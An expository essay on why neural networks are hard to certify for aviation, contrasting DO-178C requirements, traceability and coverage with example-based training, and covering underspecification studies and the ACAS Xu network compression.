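# Example data and complete requirements: why neural network behaviour is hard to specify for safety certification

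## How aviation software is assured and how a neural network is made

In safety certification, a public authority checks that a product is safe enough to enter service. The main civil aviation authorities are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). No manufacturer can fly an airliner long enough before approval to show by experience alone that its software never fails dangerously, so the authorities closely examine how the manufacturer developed it. Development is based on requirements, which are written, checkable statements of what a system or component shall do. Engineers write requirements for everything the software is meant to do, write code to meet them, and then gather evidence that the code does what the requirements state and nothing else.

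A neural network is made differently. Its developers collect examples of inputs and the right outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the network until it reproduces those outputs closely enough. Networks made this way can do things that are very hard to program by hand, such as finding a runway in a camera image, and aircraft makers would like to use them. But a set of examples is an unusual substitute for the requirements an engineer asks for. How unusual depends on what the requirements are for, and the easiest way to see that is to follow one conventional function from the whole aircraft down to its tests.

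### From the aircraft down to the code

Aviation software assurance relies mainly on three documents. ARP4754B, from the standards body SAE International, covers the development of aircraft and their systems. Its companion ARP4761A covers safety assessment, and DO-178C covers software. DO-178C came out in December 2011, and regulators recognised it in 2013 (Holloway, *Explicate ‘78*, 2015). The three documents describe ways of showing compliance that the authorities have agreed to accept, but they are not law, and an applicant may in principle propose another way.

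SAE also published a worked example, AIR6110, which develops the wheel brakes of an imaginary airliner under the previous edition, ARP4754A. *Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015) rebuilt the example in a mathematical form that a computer could check. The example starts from an aircraft function, "provide primary stopping force". Safety analysts ask how the function could fail and how bad each failure would be. In ARP4761A, this step is the aircraft functional hazard assessment. According to *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026), a preliminary assessment then examines the proposed architecture, derives safety requirements from it, and allocates assurance levels that flow down to the individual systems.

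The design assurance level (DAL) sets how rigorous the development has to be. A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing is catastrophic and calls for level A. The other levels are B for hazardous failures, C for major, D for minor and E for those with no safety effect. Level E software has no objectives to meet, according to Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?*, a vendor's guide. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), by the DEEL certification workgroup in Toulouse, says that engineers setting the level consider both the severity of a failure and how the rest of the architecture can mitigate it.

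For the brakes, the analysis produces numbered requirements. Under S18-WBS-R-0321, the loss of all wheel braking during landing or a rejected take-off "shall be extremely remote". Two others cover brakes that come on by themselves during the take-off roll. Before V1, the speed beyond which the crew can no longer safely abandon the take-off, the locking of all wheels must be extremely remote. After V1, uncommanded braking of all wheels must meet the stricter limit of extremely improbable, a distinction that somebody had to think of and write down.

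The designers then derive the architecture from the requirements. The first version in AIR6110 has one hydraulic circuit and one control unit. A preliminary safety assessment leads the designers to double both. They later replace the two control units with a single two-channel unit, which is cheaper and easier to maintain, and then discover that the design violates a requirement that the braking modes must not operate together. They fix it by changing the hydraulics. Bozzano and colleagues checked the same requirement by machine and found that the flaw affected more of the architectures than AIR6110 reports, and that the designers could have caught it one version earlier. Designers can find this kind of fault before anyone builds a brake because they can check the design against a written requirement.

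The control unit runs software that calculates a brake command for each wheel from the pedal position, the ground speed and the speed of each wheel. Under DO-178C, its developers write requirements at two levels. Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* describes high-level requirements as stating the intended behaviour at the software's boundary with the system, and low-level requirements as detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them.

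An invented example shows the difference between a high-level and a low-level requirement. If *v* is the ground speed and *w* is the speed of the tyre's rim, slip can be defined as *s* = 1 − *w*/*v*, so that a freely rolling wheel has slip 0 and a locked one has slip 1. A high-level requirement might be that the software shall release the brake on any wheel whose slip exceeds 0.2. The low-level requirement might then be that, every 10 milliseconds, the software shall set the release command for each wheel if *v* is above 5 metres per second and *s* is above 0.2. The programmer needs a minimum speed because the formula divides by *v*, but no parent requirement mentions one, and it means that the anti-skid function is off at walking pace. DO-178C calls such additions derived requirements, and developers must send them back to the safety analysts, who may object to them.

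### Traceability, testing and coverage

Traceability is the record of which item comes from which, and it has to work in both directions. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes a chain that runs from high-level requirements down to low-level requirements and then source code, with every piece of source code traceable back up. Reviewers trace downward to check whether the developers have forgotten anything, and upward to check whether they have added anything. The upward direction is less obvious but matters more for the present subject. Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012) sums up the aim as showing that software implements its requirements "and nothing else". Behaviour that no requirement accounts for is unintended behaviour, and it worries certifiers even when it looks harmless, because nobody has assessed it.

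All of this assumes that the requirements are right. Checking that assumption is called validation, while checking that the product meets the requirements is called verification. Suppose that a slip threshold of 0.2 is sensible on dry concrete but poor on a wet runway. The code can implement 0.2 perfectly and pass verification, yet the aircraft will still slide when the runway is wet. Only someone who knows about tyres and runways and reads the requirement itself is likely to catch the mistake.

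Most verification is testing, and under DO-178C testers derive their test cases from the requirements, not from the code. While the tests run, a tool records which parts of the code execute. This is called structural coverage analysis. According to *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015), which presents tools for checking an Airbus control system, the goal of the analysis is to show that the requirements-based tests are adequate or to provide data for refining them.

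Coverage analysis also finds code that no requirement calls for. Suppose a programmer, while debugging, adds a branch that releases every brake when a certain maintenance code arrives, and forgets to remove it. No requirement mentions the maintenance code, so no requirements-based test sends it, the branch never runs, and the coverage tool lists its lines as unexecuted. The developers then have to explain those lines. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the branch may be dead code that should be removed. It may also be there for mechanics to use on the ground, in which case the developers must show that it cannot run in flight.

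The required coverage depends on the assurance level. Level C requires every statement to run. Level B also requires every decision to come out both true and false. Level A adds *modified condition/decision coverage*, which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The anti-skid rule has two conditions, speed above 5 and slip above 0.2. One test with both conditions true is enough to execute the release command, but level A requires three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the speed condition false, and one with only the slip condition false.

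Coverage is an indirect check, because a line can run once, give the right answer, and still be wrong for other values. It works as well as it does because programmers tend to put separate behaviours into separate pieces of code, so unrequested behaviour is usually in untested lines. DO-178C also lists a more direct alternative, exhaustive input testing, which takes 4,096 cases for a sensor with a 12-bit reading but is infeasible for a camera.

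### How a network is made

A feed-forward neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. "Feed-forward" means that values pass in one direction, from input to output, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds numbers called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function, commonly the rule that negative results become zero. With this rule, a layer with input *x* computes max(0, *Wx* + *b*), where *W* is a table of weights and *b* is a list of biases. The last layer usually omits the nonlinear function.

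One could build a small network for the anti-skid problem (nobody would, since the rule fits on one line, but it makes the comparison easy). It takes in *v* and *w*. Three units in the middle each compute

*h*ⱼ = max(0, *a*ⱼ*v* + *c*ⱼ*w* + *b*ⱼ), for *j* = 1, 2, 3,

and the output is *u*₁*h*₁ + *u*₂*h*₂ + *u*₃*h*₃ + *d*, with a positive value meaning "release". That makes 13 parameters: nine in the middle layer and four at the end. A network that reads camera images has vastly more, but they do the same kind of work.

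Training finds values for the parameters. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, confine their survey to the form of training that aviation is considering first, offline supervised learning: developers train the network on labelled data, and they finish before the network goes into the aircraft. Each labelled example is an input *x*ᵢ with its correct output *y*ᵢ, the "ground truth". The developers choose a measure of error, for instance the average squared difference over all *N* examples,

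*L*(*θ*) = (1/*N*) Σ (*f*(*x*ᵢ; *θ*) − *y*ᵢ)²,

where *θ* stands for all the parameters together and *f* for the network. The parameters start at random values. An algorithm computes how *L* would change if each parameter moved slightly, shifts all of them a small step in the direction that lowers *L*, and repeats this many thousands of times. In short, *θ* becomes *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*), with *∇L* the list of slopes and *η* the size of the step. Only the examples enter into *L*. For any other input the result is whatever the fitted function happens to give there.

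It often gives something good, which is why anybody bothers. To find out how good, developers divide their data before they begin. In the process that Vidot and colleagues describe, they collect, clean and label the data and then split it into sets for training, validation and testing. The training set drives the adjustment of parameters. Developers use the validation set to compare versions of the network and to tune choices that training leaves alone, such as the number of layers. They hold the test set back until the end, because a network can fit the examples it has met very closely and still do badly on fresh ones. What they would like to know is the error over every input that service will bring. Nobody can compute that, so the error on the test set serves as an estimate, and it is a fair one only as far as the test data resemble what the aircraft will meet. (The word "validation" is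 a trap here. A machine learning engineer who has validated a model has measured its error on some held-out examples. An aviation engineer who has validated a requirement has established that it is the right requirement.)

After testing, the developers freeze the parameters, so the network no longer learns in service. The same input gives the same output every time, apart from small numerical differences between computers. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a trained model's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, even though engineers describe its performance with statistics. The difficulty for certification therefore does not come from the network changing its behaviour in flight.

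### Where the two practices part

It does not come from the code either, at least in the ordinary sense. The program that runs a frozen network is a short set of loops that multiply, add and replace negative numbers with zero. An engineer can write low-level requirements for it ("multiply the input by this table") and trace every line to them. But the values in the table cannot each be traced to a higher-level requirement. Suppose that training has set *c*₂ to −1.1 in the small network above. That number implements no particular requirement, and changing it may shift the output for a wide range of speeds at once. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee that writes aviation's machine learning standard, likewise states that the machine has developed the low-level design and that this design is not directly traceable to functional needs.

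Vidot and colleagues acknowledge that avionics has long relied on databases and configuration files, and the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) records that DO-178C introduced a category for such material, the parameter data item. A neural network's weights could be supplied as another such file, and it would load correctly. But an entry in a configuration file normally has a meaning of its own, such as a speed limit or the length of a runway, and a reviewer can look up whether it is right. The coefficients of a conventional control law can also be checked, because an engineer has derived them from equations that another engineer can go through. A single weight has no correct value to look up, since it is right, if that word applies, only in combination with all the others.

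Structural coverage is a worse problem, because it still appears to work. Every input passes through every unit of a network, so the same code runs each time. The only decision in the loop is whether a value is negative, and in a network of any size a single input will usually produce both cases. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that one test case can give 100% coverage. Coverage analysis exposed the forgotten maintenance branch because that branch had its own lines of code. If a network has somehow learned to release all the brakes at some peculiar combination of speeds, the same multiplications produce both that behaviour and the good behaviour. The tool reports full coverage after the first test, and the certifier learns almost nothing from that figure, even though it is accurate.

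For the anti-skid rule, developers could write better requirements and train the network to meet them. Vidot and colleagues give a harder case, a function that detects a runway in an image. Nobody can describe in text, or in a model, every way a runway may look across different weather, light and sensor quirks. Developers therefore use images, possibly millions of them, and Vidot and colleagues describe them as "betting" that the data will complete the capture of requirements. Engineers then have to describe the operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions and inputs within which the component is meant to work, and show that the images represent it sufficiently. If they get this wrong, or if the labels contain errors, training may introduce behaviour that the usual activities can neither measure nor prevent.

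This conflicts with the accepted standards but, on Vidot and colleagues' reading, not with the regulations behind them. They summarise EASA's rule as requiring avionic systems to safely perform their intended function under all foreseeable conditions, and they expect no change to it for networks trained offline. However, there is no agreed way to show that a network complies.

In 2019 SAE and EUROCAE, the European standards body, set up a joint committee of companies, authorities and universities. On 30 April 2021 the committee issued a 61-page Statement of Concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), numbered AIR6988 and ER-022. It reviews the existing standards and assesses whether they are compatible with typical machine learning development. Bezzecchi and colleagues report its conclusion that traditional development assurance methods are not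 sufficient on their own to give adequate confidence. The conclusion rests on specialists' consensus about what their own standards assume, not on an experiment. That seems the right sort of evidence for this kind of question, and one of the concerns, the coverage problem, is easy to confirm by looking at the code.

Bezzecchi and colleagues list several concerns that bear directly on specification. The existing standards do not provide for specifications that consist of data, or for the uncertainty these bring. Defining a model by data disrupts requirements capture, traceability and the explicit representation of a design. Unintended behaviour becomes harder to predict and to detect by conventional validation and verification. The quality of the model depends heavily on whether the training data are complete, correct and representative, so a gap in the data can itself lead to unintended behaviour.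 In the brake software, a missing requirement might have shown up as a few unexplained lines of code. But if the training images include no runway under fresh snow, the network will still return an answer when given an image of one, and inspecting its code will not reveal the gap.

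## What a complete specification says and what examples say

An engineer can record what a product should do by writing a rule, such as "release the brake on any wheel whose slip exceeds 0.2", or by collecting labelled images. One definition covers both, even though they look very different.

### Specifications as relations

Let *X* be the set of inputs that a component can receive and *Y* the set of outputs it can produce. A specification is a relation *S* between them, the set of pairs (*x*, *y*) in which *y* is an acceptable output for *x*. *S*(*x*) is the set of all acceptable outputs for *x*. It may contain one output or many. For example, a runway detector that places a corner of the runway two pixels off might still be good enough. Engineers also choose the permitted inputs, a subset *D* of *X*. For a learned component, *D* corresponds to the operational design domain. A component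 that computes the function *f* meets the specification if *f*(*x*) belongs to *S*(*x*) for every *x* in *D*.

Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, put the same idea in the notation of program verification:

∀*x*, *y*: *P*(*x*) ⇒ *Q*(*x*, *y*).

If an input *x* satisfies the precondition *P*, then *x* and the network's output *y* must together satisfy the postcondition *Q*. In the anti-skid rule, *P* is "speed above 5 metres per second and slip above 0.2", and *Q* is "the release command is on".

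A complete specification gives the acceptable outputs for every permitted input, and it can be short. For example, a specification for sorting can require that the output list be in ascending order and contain exactly the same numbers as the input list. Exactly one output meets both conditions for each of infinitely many inputs. Seshia and colleagues mention sorting as a task people have tried to teach neural networks, and they expect traditional complete specifications to apply to such programs.

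Without the condition that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, the specification of sorting would be partial. It would constrain only the order of the output, so a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. A specification can also be partial because it covers only some inputs. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) proposes using "safety cases" to assure the safety of a network that has no formal specification. Engineers write each case to describe a set of conditions in which they want a certain output, and then check that the network produces that output in all of those conditions. The safety cases don't constrain what the network does in any other conditions.

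A pointwise specification is a finite list of inputs with their correct outputs, (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*_N, *y*_N). It allows only *y*ᵢ at *x*ᵢ and does not constrain the output for any other input. A labelled dataset is the usual example. The specification is complete only if the list includes every input in *D*, as a table with 4,096 rows does for a 12-bit sensor.

### Completeness relative to what people want

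If *S*(*x*) contains every possible output, engineers may have considered *x* and decided that any output would do, as they might for the anti-skid release command while the aircraft stands at the gate with its brakes off. It is also possible that nobody considered *x* at all. *S*(*x*) is the same in both cases. A mathematician could prove that a specification has an entry for every input, but someone has to ask people what they wanted to find out whether the entries are right.

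The Overarching Properties build this comparison into the definition of an acceptable product. They came out of a workshop that the FAA sponsored in December 2015, and their creators intended them as a short list of properties that would justify approving any product, however its makers had developed it. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains the three:

- Intent: the defined intended behaviour is correct and complete relative to the desired behaviour.
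- Correctness: under foreseeable operating conditions, the implementation is correct with respect to its defined intended behaviour.
- Innocuity: if the defined intended behaviour does not require some part of the implementation, that part has no unacceptable impact.

The desired behaviour is what the stakeholders need and want, including anything the safety assessment and regulations add. The defined intended behaviour is the record of that behaviour, typically a set of requirements. An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment. Holloway notes that his document is not official guidance, and that nobody has yet shown conclusively that the three properties are enough.

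Completeness over inputs compares the record with *D*, while Intent compares it with what people want. A specification can satisfy either without the other. The slip threshold of 0.2 gives an answer for every wheel at every speed above the minimum, but that answer may be wrong on a wet runway, in which case the record fails Intent. A specification with no entry for an aircraft at the gate is incomplete, but it may still satisfy Intent if nobody wants any particular behaviour there.

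Applicants must also state, but need not justify, the assumption that the stakeholders have the knowledge to express the desired behaviour. This is reasonable for wheel brakes but more doubtful for finding a runway in an image, since people who can do that at a glance cannot write down how they do it.

### Five data points and two functions

A small example shows how much a pointwise specification can leave open. Suppose that the desired behaviour is *y* = *x* for every *x* between −2 and 2, and that the developers have recorded it as five examples, at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Now compare two functions:

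*f*(*x*) = *x* and *g*(*x*) = *x* + 5 sin(π*x*).

The sine of any whole multiple of π is zero, so *g* agrees with *f* at all five examples. The training error *L* is exactly zero for both, so the examples give no reason to prefer *f*. But at 0.5, *f* gives 0.5 and *g* gives 5.5, and at 1.5, *f* gives 1.5 and *g* gives −3.5.

More examples would rule out this particular *g*, but the same trick works on any finite list. If a function fits the examples, it still fits them perfectly after we add any multiple of the product (*x* − *x*₁)(*x* − *x*₂)…(*x* − *x*_N), because the product is zero at every example. The product is not zero at any other input, so the right multiple can make the output there any value. For the five integers the product equals about 1.41 at 0.5, and adding 70.8 times the product to *f* moves the output at 0.5 to about 100.

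One might suspect that only contrived formulas behave like this. But an ordinary network with four units in its middle layer can do much the same:

−2 + max(0, *x* + 2) + 10 max(0, *x*) − 20 max(0, *x* − 0.5) + 10 max(0, *x* − 1).

This function equals *x* from −2 to 0, rises to 5.5 at *x* = 0.5, falls to 1 at *x* = 1, and equals *x* again from 1 to 2. It fits all five examples.

In the vocabulary of the Overarching Properties, if the five examples are the whole record of what the developers wanted, then *g* possesses Correctness, because it agrees with all five. Intent is not satisfied, because the developers wanted *y* = *x* on the whole interval but recorded it at only five points. Checking for Innocuity might still reveal the problem, since an inspector reading the formula for *g* could point to the sine term and ask why it is there. An inspector could do the same with the four-unit network,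 where the weights 10, −20 and 10 produce the bump. In a network with millions of weights, the unwanted behaviour would not be in any part that an inspector could identify.

### How much a dataset leaves open

The interval from −2 to 2 has infinitely many points, whereas a digital component has finitely many inputs. Even so, when the inputs are images, there are far too many to list. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, consists of 28 × 28 pixel images in which each pixel has one of 256 grey levels. There are 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possible images of this kind. MNIST has 60,000 training examples, which is roughly one in every 10¹⁸⁸³ possible images.

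This comparison overstates the problem, because nearly all of those pictures are grey static, which an engineer could reasonably exclude from *D*. The remainder is still far too large to list. An engineer could take one clear picture of a 7 and, for each pixel, either leave it alone or move it one grey level towards the middle of the scale. These choices give 2⁷⁸⁴ possible pictures, about 10²³⁶, and a person would see the same 7 in all of them.

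There are too many possible inputs to list the correct output for each, but a rule can cover them all, as *y* = *x* does for infinitely many inputs. The size of the input space therefore matters only when nobody has a rule. Nobody has one for recognising digits, and Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that writing a proper one by hand would be no easier than programming a solution directly.

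### The argument against certification by example

The case against relying on examples runs as follows:

1. To assure a product, developers must cover all of its behaviour with validated requirements.
2. Examples constrain the output at finitely many inputs.
3. At every other input the output depends on the network's architecture and on details of its training, and no requirement states what the output should be there.
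4. Therefore no requirement covers most of the network's behaviour, and developers cannot assure it.

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, write that certification regimes require correct and complete specifications before operation, and Vidot and colleagues treat capturing requirements correctly and completely as one of the fundamentals of avionics development. The demand to cover all behaviour is too strong if taken literally, because innocuity allows behaviour that nobody asked for as long as it does no harm. Holloway's practical reason for allowing it is that a manufacturer may want to reuse an existing item and need only part of what it does. A fairer demand is that developers must either require a behaviour or show that it is harmless.

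This concession is less useful for a neural network than for conventional software, because someone has to find the extra behaviour before judging it, and a network has no unexecuted lines of code to reveal it. Even so, an incomplete record need not prevent every useful safety claim. Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding* lists a case study of a neural network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply. The analysts could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness because their data were limited, but they did establish Innocuity. That is not enough for approval, which requires all three.

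It is also unclear whether aircraft are safe because of complete requirements. Aviation software has a good safety record, but Graydon and Holloway point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether the standards for such software "work". There is therefore better evidence that authorities demand coverage than that coverage prevents accidents. An authority could accept other evidence without contradicting any experiment, but it would be departing from a practice that has accompanied a very good record, so caution seems justified.

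If the developers have nothing except examples, they constrain the function at only finitely many inputs. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) likewise calls a dataset an incomplete description of the problem at best. But a little general knowledge can add a great deal. Suppose the engineers in the five-point problem also require that the output never fall as the input rises. Seshia and colleagues call this property monotonicity and give the example of a bank, which should not refuse a loan to one applicant and grant it to another who earns less but is otherwise identical. A function that passes through (0, 0) and (1, 1) without ever falling must give a value between 0 and 1 at 0.5. This rules out the function *g*, and no output on the interval can be wrong by as much as 1. With examples at every tenth, no output could be wrong by as much as 0.1.

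Monotonicity is precise and developers can check it, although it compares two inputs and so does not quite fit the definition of a specification as a relation between one input and its outputs. Examples alone do not constrain the output at a new input, whether there are five or a million, but once a general statement such as monotonicity is added, each further example narrows the range of outputs allowed at neighbouring inputs.

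### What decides the output between the examples

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), the DEEL workgroup's white paper, attributes the difference between the function people want and the function they get to three kinds of error. Approximation error arises because the developers choose a family of functions, such as networks of a certain size, and even the best member of the family may differ from the target. Estimation error arises because the training data are a sample, so the member that fits the sample best may not be the best overall. Optimisation error arises because the training algorithm may not find the member that fits the sample best.

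In the five-point problem, if the developers allow only straight lines, *f* is the only function that fits, and the output at 0.5 has to be 0.5. If they allow networks with four units, the function with the bump also fits. The examples are the same in both cases, so the architecture determines whether 5.5 is a possible output. Restricting the family to straight lines happens to be right here, but only someone who already knows that the target is a straight line can justify the restriction.

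Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, found an effect of this kind in a network for automated driving. The network receives 84 numbers describing the car's own speed history, the nearest vehicles around it and the road, and suggests how the car should move. One safety rule is that the network must never suggest a large velocity to the left when a vehicle is on that side. They checked that the training data contained no such manoeuvre. Then they translated each trained network into linear constraints, some on whole-number variables, and used a solver to look for the highest leftward velocity the network could suggest with a vehicle on the left.

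They did this for several networks of different sizes, all trained on the same data. The maximum velocity was 0.69 metres per second for the 4 × 10 network, 0.47 for the 4 × 20, 2.11 for the 4 × 25 and 1.73 for the 4 × 50, so the highest of these figures was more than four times the lowest. The solver ran out of time before finding the maximum for the largest network, 4 × 60, but it did prove that the velocity never exceeds 3 metres per second. Cheng and colleagues report, with some surprise, that not all of the networks could guarantee the safety property. One short case study of a handful of networks cannot show how common such differences are, but it does show that networks trained on the same clean data can have different worst cases, and that nobody could have predicted from the data which network would have which.

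The argument therefore holds for a network whose only specification is its examples, and it weakens as soon as developers can add true general statements about the output. Whether "most of the network's behaviour" is unspecified depends on how inputs are counted. The examples leave the output unspecified for almost all possible inputs, but the inputs that give trouble might be a tiny share of those the network receives in service. Critics and defenders of neural networks disagree largely about which of these measures matters.

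### Objections and replies

Conventional requirements are incomplete too, and people still certify aircraft. Holloway cites the conventional wisdom that many software errors, some would say most, are really errors in the requirements. Rueß and Burton add that many automated systems work in an "open context", an environment that nobody can describe fully enough to define the right behaviour for every set of conditions. They call the resulting difference between the intended and the specified function a semantic gap. They also distinguish difficulties caused by the task from those caused by the technique. An open context comes from the task, so a hand-written program for driving through a city would face it too. Aviation makes some allowance for conditions that nobody could foresee. Holloway's definition of foreseeable operating conditions includes all *known* normal and abnormal conditions,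 which excludes those that no developer or regulator could have known about.

All of this is correct, and it refutes the idea that neural networks fall short of a standard that other software meets. Both kinds of development leave gaps, but conventional practice has ways of bringing many of its gaps to somebody's attention. The minimum speed in the anti-skid rule, for example, reached the safety analysts as a derived requirement. When training images leave a gap, the fitting procedure fills it without producing anything for the analysts to read.

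Cheng and colleagues give a more ambitious reply, that the data are themselves a new kind of specification. They write that a neural network's specification combines data, in which the knowledge is implicit, with conventional rules such as traffic laws. They propose that certification should include validating the data, for instance by making sure that the training set contains no risky driving. They also propose linking individual neurons to recognisable features and using formal analysis to check the written rules.

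Treating data this way lets reviewers look for errors in it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged to be cancerous, so the ink was an excellent clue in the training images, but it would be missing when the network had to make the diagnosis itself. In terms of Intent, the record is not correct, and a reviewer validating the data could discover this by noticing the ink.

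Validation is much weaker against an incomplete record. In the driving case, the data passed the check but the networks still differed, so Cheng and colleagues needed a written rule and a solver to tell them apart. The statistical counterpart of completeness is representativeness. A representative sample has the important characteristics of the whole population in similar proportions. Delseny and colleagues state that nobody can demonstrate that a sample is representative without knowing the population's distribution. They mention partial remedies, such as ecologists' practice of sampling a habitat until the count of species stops rising. For images, the workgroup concludes that developers cannot guarantee representativeness in advance but can detect some cases where it is missing.

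Data can serve as a specification even though it isn't text. One of the case studies that Daw and Holloway list is an uncrewed aircraft for which a physical model, rather than traditional requirements, defines the intended behaviour. But an engineer can put a new input into a physical model and get an answer, whereas a dataset has no answer for an input it does not contain unless someone adds a rule for extending the examples to new cases. The developers were unable to write that rule.

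The most practical objection is that networks generalise well. A network trained on the five integers would most likely produce something close to a straight line, not 5 sin(π*x*). If a network gives the right answer on thousands of held-out examples, it has evidently learned more than a list of training examples. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) accepts that the input space is too large to test completely and instead applies probability and statistics to a sample.

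This is a good answer to the claim that behaviour away from the training examples is arbitrary. A test on points drawn at random from the interval would expose *g* almost at once. But test accuracy is an average, so it can be high despite rare failures. If the bump in the four-unit network were narrowed to lie between 0.5 and 0.501, it would occupy one part in 4,000 of the interval, and 1,000 random test points would all miss it with a probability of about 78%. If they did, the network would score 100% and still give 5.5 where it should give 0.5. Training would hardly ever produce this particular spike, but a requirement that uncommanded braking be extremely improbable is about rare events, and a test of ordinary size contains few or none of them.

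A test score is also reliable only for inputs that resemble the test examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the photograph collection ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting values of the parameters. On the ordinary test images their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so a developer would have had no reason to prefer one copy to another. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones.

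Even on the ordinary images, two copies with nearly the same accuracy disagreed on 16% of the pictures on average. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data. Larger models that had first been trained on a much bigger collection of images did better, averaging 55.5% on the pixelated images with a standard deviation of 0.8 points and disagreeing on 6.4% of the ordinary ones. On images with altered contrast, their standard deviation was still 1.9 points. These distortions were severe, and the experiments date from 2020. Adding pixelated images to the training set would presumably narrow the spread on pixelated images, but a developer would have to anticipate pixelation to do this.

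The same thing happened with less artificial changes. D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. On photographs from a type of camera not used in training, the copies' performance varied more than on the standard test set. Two copies that estimated risk almost identically for the familiar cameras differed markedly for the new one. The equivalent for an aircraft maker would be two runway detectors that have the same test score but behave differently after a change of camera supplier.

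Good performance under new conditions does not prove that a model has learned the intended behaviour either. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a method for deliberately training several models that perform alike on familiar data but differently on unfamiliar data, and warns that any one of them may do well on the unfamiliar data by accident. It proposes adding more information about the task. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) tries this for prostate cancer, using clinicians' experience to correct models that the data alone leave underspecified.

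## Tasks with a reference function and tasks without one

Engineers cannot write down how to recognise a runway, so they have to rely on examples. For some other tasks they already have an algorithm or a table, and they train a network to imitate it because the original is too slow or too large for the aircraft's computers. The original is a reference function. It gives the correct output, so developers can judge the network by whether its output matches.

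Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests an altitude to the pilot, is a simple case. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, report that a compact neural network replaces a computationally intensive algorithm. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* describes the function as a modest system, which is partly why Collins chose it. It is at level D, the pilot can ignore its advice, and the FAA has approved a method for showing that it complies.

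The algorithm's slowness matters only in flight. On the ground, engineers can run it on any input and compare its answer with the network's. If the training examples left out heavy aircraft in strong headwinds, the algorithm can supply the missing answers, which no collection of runway photographs can do. The engineers still have to decide how closely the network must match the algorithm. They might require its altitude to be within 500 feet of the algorithm's, or accept any altitude at which the aircraft burns at most 1% more fuel than it would at the algorithm's (both figures are invented). Either requirement would be a complete one-sentence specification. Verifying that the network meets it would still be difficult, because nobody can test every combination of weight, wind and temperature.

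### The ACAS Xu tables

A much-studied example is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), a family of systems that advise how to avoid other aircraft. The version for uncrewed aircraft, ACAS Xu, can recommend turns as well as climbs and descents. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes how the designers of ACAS Xu produced the rules for turning. They modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next situations with given probabilities. They then used dynamic programming to compute a score for every action in every situation, favouring actions that avoid collisions without needless alerts.

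Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. One of the five possible advisories is "clear of conflict", meaning the aircraft need not turn. The other four are a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second), each to the left or right. Each advisory *a* has a score *Q*(*s*, *a*) in situation *s*, and the system issues the advisory with the highest score.

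To store the scores, the designers divided each quantity into steps. The original table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing grid points where the scores changed smoothly cut it by a factor of 180, to just over 2 gigabytes. The smaller table still has 120 million situations with five scores each, or 600 million numbers. Older avionics cannot hold 2 gigabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues estimate that anything under 120 megabytes would be small enough.

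Their first network takes the seven quantities as input and outputs the five scores. It has six hidden layers and about 600,000 parameters, which fit in 2.4 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the size of the table.

A network can closely match the table's scores and still choose a different advisory. If the table scores a left turn at −2.0 and a right turn at −2.1, a network that gives −2.1 and −2.0 is only 0.1 out on each, but it would turn the aircraft right instead of left. Julian and colleagues therefore changed the measure of error to penalise more heavily underrating the table's best advisory or overrating any of the others. With ordinary squared error, the network reproduced 72–74% of the table's turning advisories. With the new measure, it reproduced 90–94%, and over the whole grid it chose a different advisory from the table at 2.02% of the points.

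The network also took fifty times as long as the table to give an answer. Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Each has about 11,000 parameters, and only one needs to run at a time, so the set is slightly faster than the table.

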